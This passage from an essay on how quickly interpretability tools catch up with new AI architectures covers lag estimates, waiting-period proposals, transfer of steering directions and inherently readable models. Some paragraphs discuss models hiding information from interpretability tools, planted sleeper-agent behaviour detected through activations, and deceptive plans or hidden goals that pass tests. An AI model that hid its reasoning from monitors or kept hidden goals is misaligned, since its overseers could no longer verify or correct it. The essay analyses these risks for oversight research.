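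| Mamba (December 2023) | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months (partial) to 10 months | 10 months, research model | Not reached |
| Hybrids (March 2024) | By mid-2025 | By mid-2025 | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months | Not reached |
| Diffusion language models (February 2025) | At most 11 months | At most 11 months | Partial, 11 months | 1 year, research models | Not reached |

Newer architectures mostly have shorter lags, but they aren't necessarily easier to interpret. The dictionaries for CNNs, production language transformers, vision transformers and Mamba all date from 2024, soon after researchers got SAEs to work on a small transformer. The lags for this milestone range from ten months to more than eleven years mainly because the architectures appeared in different years. The important question for a new architecture is therefore whether existing methods suit it or researchers have to invent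 a new one.

### An architecture published in January 2027

Suppose a company publishes a new architecture in January 2027 that later displaces the transformer. Interpretability would catch up at very different times depending on which measured lag is added to that date.

| Milestone | At the pace of CNNs | At the pace of language transformers | At the pace of Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-outs | December 2027 | By January 2029 | April 2027 |
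| Causal tests | Unclear | December 2028 to November 2029 | May 2027 |
| Traced circuit | April 2034 | June 2032 | August 2027 (partial) to November 2027 |
| Feature dictionary | After January 2038 | December 2033 | November 2027, research model |
| Automated tracing of single answers | No precedent | October 2034 | Not before 2030 |

The two slower schedules are probably too pessimistic, because they include years when hardly anyone was trying to trace circuits. Mamba's pace is more realistic if the new architecture also has a vector at each position that probes and SAEs can read. But the first circuits and SAEs for Mamba were for small research models, and it took over two years for anyone to train a dictionary on a production hybrid. At that pace, the new architecture would get one in March 2029.

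Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their separate methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

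Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast has also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029.

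If the forecast is right, researchers would have little time even if they worked as fast as they did on Mamba. By November 2027 they would have explained how a small version of the new architecture does one simple task, while the most capable models might already be doing most of the research on their successors. At the pace of research on early language transformers, they might not even have reliable read-outs by then.

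### What a waiting period would allow

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provision, under which a developer that trains a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The provision limits this one use of the model and does not set a minimum gap between releases.

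Ninety days could be enough to produce useful tools for a familiar architecture, since Anthropic published a feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet 78 days after releasing the model. It would probably be too short for a new architecture, because even Mamba's first read-out took about 90 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's own experimental commitment is a wait of only 14 days.

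A developer's own researchers would have more time than these figures suggest. They know the architecture before the company finishes training the large model, so they can practise on smaller versions. Outsiders usually have to wait for a publication or a release.

The wait would also delay automation less than one might expect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent. But they suggest a delay of at most half the ten months that the induction circuit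 in Mamba took.

The proposal would let a government agency extend the wait substantially, and the agency could do so when a model has an unfamiliar architecture. A company would find it hard to wait that long on its own. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How AI could shorten the lag

When the next architecture arrives, many more people will be working on interpretability than when the transformer was introduced in 2017, and they will have free software and worked examples to copy. The first transformer circuits were found late mainly because few people were looking for them, so having more researchers should by itself help shorten the next lag.

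AI could add to that workforce, and language models already do some of the routine work. Anthropic used one to label the features in its dictionaries, a technique Amodei calls autointerpretability. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six main directions in the field. The next step is for AI agents to choose the experiments, run them and revise the explanation.

Much of this work takes so little compute that agents can repeat it many times. One recent comparison of 16 language models took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and researchers found the partial name circuit in Mamba using workstation graphics cards. Patching experiments give a numerical result, such as the share of a model's performance that a circuit preserves, so an agent can tell whether a change improved its circuit.

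Checking whether an explanation is right is harder. Barez and colleagues point out that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks and that methods often optimise for different things. For example, a common automatic score for features can be similar for trained and random models. An agent that maximises such a score could produce thousands of plausible descriptions without improving understanding. Barez and colleagues suggest building tasks and toy models with known circuits, which would give agents a reliable target, though success on toy models might not carry over to large ones.

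METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up covers AI progress at Anthropic in general, so interpretability may have sped up by more or less. If AI speeds up the design of new architectures by the same factor, the lag will be shorter in months, but new architectures will also replace old ones sooner.

### Carrying tools between models

Researchers could reuse the results of earlier work as well as its methods. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 110 ordered source-target pairs.

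For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually halfway or three-quarters of the way through the layers. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the target's vector $y$ from the source's vector $x$:

$$y\approx xW+b$$

Once they had the map, they could take a direction found in the source and convert it into a direction in the target.

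One of these was a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too. To measure how well a carried direction works, Armstrong and colleagues compared its effect with that of the target's own direction:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and $E_0$ is that share without any intervention. If the target's own direction raises refusals from 0% to 80% and the carried direction raises them to 60%, the recovery $R$ is 75%.

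They also carried a direction that helps a model pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions, where $E$ is accuracy. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
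| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery from 54% to 102%, slightly better than the target's own direction. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the result isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

The map fails in directions along which its training prompts don't vary. Suppose two models represent everything identically in two dimensions, and the tool points along (0.6, 0.8). If the prompts vary only in the first dimension, the map learns nothing about the second and maps the tool to (0.6, 0), which is 53 degrees off. Armstrong and colleagues call the share of the tool's length that the map preserves, here 0.6, its coverage. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Researchers can calculate coverage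 without labels from the target model, so they could check it before relying on a tool there.

All 11 models are from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral families, and all are transformers that write text from left to right. They have between 16 and 80 layers and come from different developers. The pairs therefore test changes in size and training, but not a change of architecture. (The refusal figures cover only 100 pairs, because Mistral-7B refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target.)

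The method might still work on a different architecture, because it needs only a vector from each model, and Mamba has a residual stream whose features correlate well with a transformer's. But in the 2024 steering tests on Mamba, even directions found in Mamba itself had little effect on refusal. Armstrong and colleagues also did not try to transfer SAE features or circuits, which take much more work to find.

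Transferring a refusal direction from another model saves hardly any work, since researchers can build one in the target model from the same 32 prompts and recover 97% of the effect. Transfer is more useful when labels are scarce. On ARC-Challenge, a direction built in the target model without labels did worse than no direction, while the transferred one recovered 88% of the improvement. Transfer could give researchers a few good read-outs of a new architecture within days, but it wouldn't explain how the architecture computes anything.

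### Why the next lag could be longer

Models may differ more in their computation than in how they represent the input. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They then compared the layers of different models with CKA, the similarity measure researchers had used to compare vision transformers with CNNs. The average similarity was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after.

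This doesn't prove that the models reason differently. They have different vocabularies, so their last layers prepare scores for different sets of tokens, which could lower the similarity even if the reasoning were the same. Both Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku also go from Dallas to Texas to Austin when they name the state capital, which is a clear example of similar computation.

The high similarity in the early layers is also hard to interpret. In a control experiment, Usama and Chang found an average similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture or the input rather than from training. All 16 models are transformers, so a model with a new architecture might be less similar to them than they are to each other.

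They also tested whether models use the information that their representations share. A probe trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. Here too, a simple alternative explanation is that a model may represent how likely it is to be right without using that to choose its answer. Still, the experiment shows that a probe transferring between models doesn't necessarily read something that affects their output.

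These findings are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who worked mostly in the middle layers and used their correctness directions to score answers, not to steer the models. Together, the results suggest that read-outs of a prompt's meaning will carry over to a new architecture more easily than explanations of how a model reaches its answer. Similarly, probes and lenses worked on Mamba within months, but researchers still can't explain most of the name circuit.

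Secrecy could cause a longer delay than any of these technical differences. Google published the transformer, and anyone could download BERT's weights about sixteen months later. If a company introduces the next architecture in a closed product, outside researchers may not know what to study, and linear maps won't help because they require the target model's activations. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access similar to an employee's. They could examine a secret architecture, but a few evaluators can't replace the thousands of researchers who can work on a public one.

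Faster turnover would also reduce the value of each new tool. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a dictionary that takes 11 weeks to build is ready 42% of the way through that period. With a three-month cycle, it is ready 85% of the way through.

The next architecture may also do more of its reasoning in activations instead of text, as models such as Coconut and Huginn already do in part. Researchers can now check an explanation of a model's internal features against the reasoning it writes out, and they would have less text to use for this. Barez and colleagues also suggest that capable models could learn to hide information from interpretability tools, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. If so, the lag might never fully close, because better tools would lead models to develop representations that are harder to interpret.

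### Whether access to the weights is enough

In the essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that being able to observe and change everything inside an AI system gives its developers a big advantage over it. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Belrose later co-authored the 2024 study that tested steering on Mamba.

This advantage doesn't depend on the architecture. To train a network, developers calculate how a small change in each weight $\theta$ would affect a loss $L$, which measures how far the outputs are from what they want. They then change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

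$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

The step size is $\eta$. The same procedure works on a CNN, a transformer or Mamba, and nobody has to know what any weight means.

One objection is that after a change of architecture, developers can still read every weight without understanding what the weights do, because many of the dictionaries and circuits that explained the old weights no longer apply. Belrose and Pope would probably reply that their argument doesn't depend on this kind of understanding. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose said that their arguments don't require future AI to resemble a language model, and that they apply as long as developers use "some kind of white-box optimization" to align it.

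The evidence partly supports this reply. Developers could train Mamba from the day it appeared, and four months later researchers could steer some of its behaviour without knowing any of its circuits. Simple tools can also help with detection. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers used the activations of "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss, to detect that behaviour. But other researchers had planted the behaviour, so those detecting it already knew it was there.

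Training is less helpful for checking its own results. The loss usually depends only on a model's outputs, and many different networks can produce the same good outputs on the training data, including some that may behave badly in situations the data doesn't cover. The gradient shows how to lower the loss, but not which of these networks the developers ended up with. Interpretability might distinguish between them, and developers partly lose this ability when they change architecture. They can still change the model as easily as before, but they have a harder time verifying what they changed.

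How much this matters depends on a separate disagreement about what training does to a model's values, which the history of the lag can't settle. Belrose and Pope believe that networks learn human values easily, so ordinary training would make a model safe before it became capable enough to be dangerous. If they are right, a year or two without good interpretability tools is a modest risk, but it is a serious one if training often produces goals that only look right in tests.

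Better interpretability could also make the next architecture arrive sooner, because researchers who can see where a network is inefficient may be able to design a better one. Zeiler and Fergus improved AlexNet this way, but the Circuits researchers' later doubts suggest that the effect has been small so far.

### Models built to be readable

Developers could avoid part of the lag by training models to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model that Guide Labs trained this way.

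The team first needed a list of concepts. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, reduced these to about 33,000 concepts and trained a model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. They then put a concept module between the transformer and the layer that scores the next tokens. In simplified form, the score of a token $y$ is

$$\ell_y=\sum_k c_k\,(e_k\cdot W_y)+r\cdot W_y.$$

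Here $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, $W_y$ is the output direction for the token and $r$ covers everything the named concepts don't. Suppose a cooking concept has a strength of 2 and its direction adds 1.5 per unit to the score of "oven". If the rest adds 1, the total is 4, and three-quarters comes from the cooking concept. Because the sum is exact, developers can see how much each concept contributed and change the output by raising or lowering $c_k$.

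Earlier attempts to build readable models, such as Anthropic's SoLU, reduced performance or left features hidden elsewhere in the model. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale, and the models' use of the named concepts improved. The finished model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison with and without the module is better evidence of its effect on performance, because the other models also differ in data and training.

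The recipe worked on both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones, so it might survive some changes of architecture. A model built this way would have a feature dictionary at release. But the transformer below the concept module is as hard to interpret as any other. The module shows which concepts led to a word but not how the model arrived at them, and a deceptive plan might be in $r$ rather than in a labeled concept. The largest model in these experiments is also small compared with those of leading companies, which would have to accept the penalty on far more expensive models.

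### Requiring tools before deployment

Governments could require developers to have certain interpretability tools before deploying a model with a new architecture. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to mandate interpretability tests, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they test their models, including with interpretability. His 2026 proposals go further and include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

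A law could require a developer to show that probes and activation patching work on the new architecture, and that auditors can use these tools to find flaws that another team has secretly planted. This would be a more specific requirement than full understanding. At Mamba's pace, the basic tools would take about four months. The audit would be more important because it would give some idea of how often the tools miss a problem.

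Even a successful audit could give false confidence. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often study a simpler stand-in for the model, such as an SAE or a transcoder. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the stand-in, the real model may still have one. Regulators would need other safeguards, particularly for problems that nobody knows how to plant realistically.

Barez and colleagues also oppose requiring complete understanding before deployment. They argue that such a requirement may be impractical and would delay useful applications and the feedback that comes from real use. They would generally let developers deploy models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with stricter rules where the stakes are high.

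People disagree much more about how much time is needed. Amodei wrote in 2025 that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead over their rivals to improve interpretability. That would cover the ten months that Mamba's first circuit and dictionary took, but not the five to seven years that language transformers needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is far too short.

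A requirement that new architectures be interpretable would be easy for developers to meet when existing methods suit the architecture. Alibaba released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen3.5, a hybrid model, within three months of releasing the model. If an architecture needed new methods, the developer would face a delay of unknown length, which would give it a strong commercial reason to prefer designs that researchers can already interpret.
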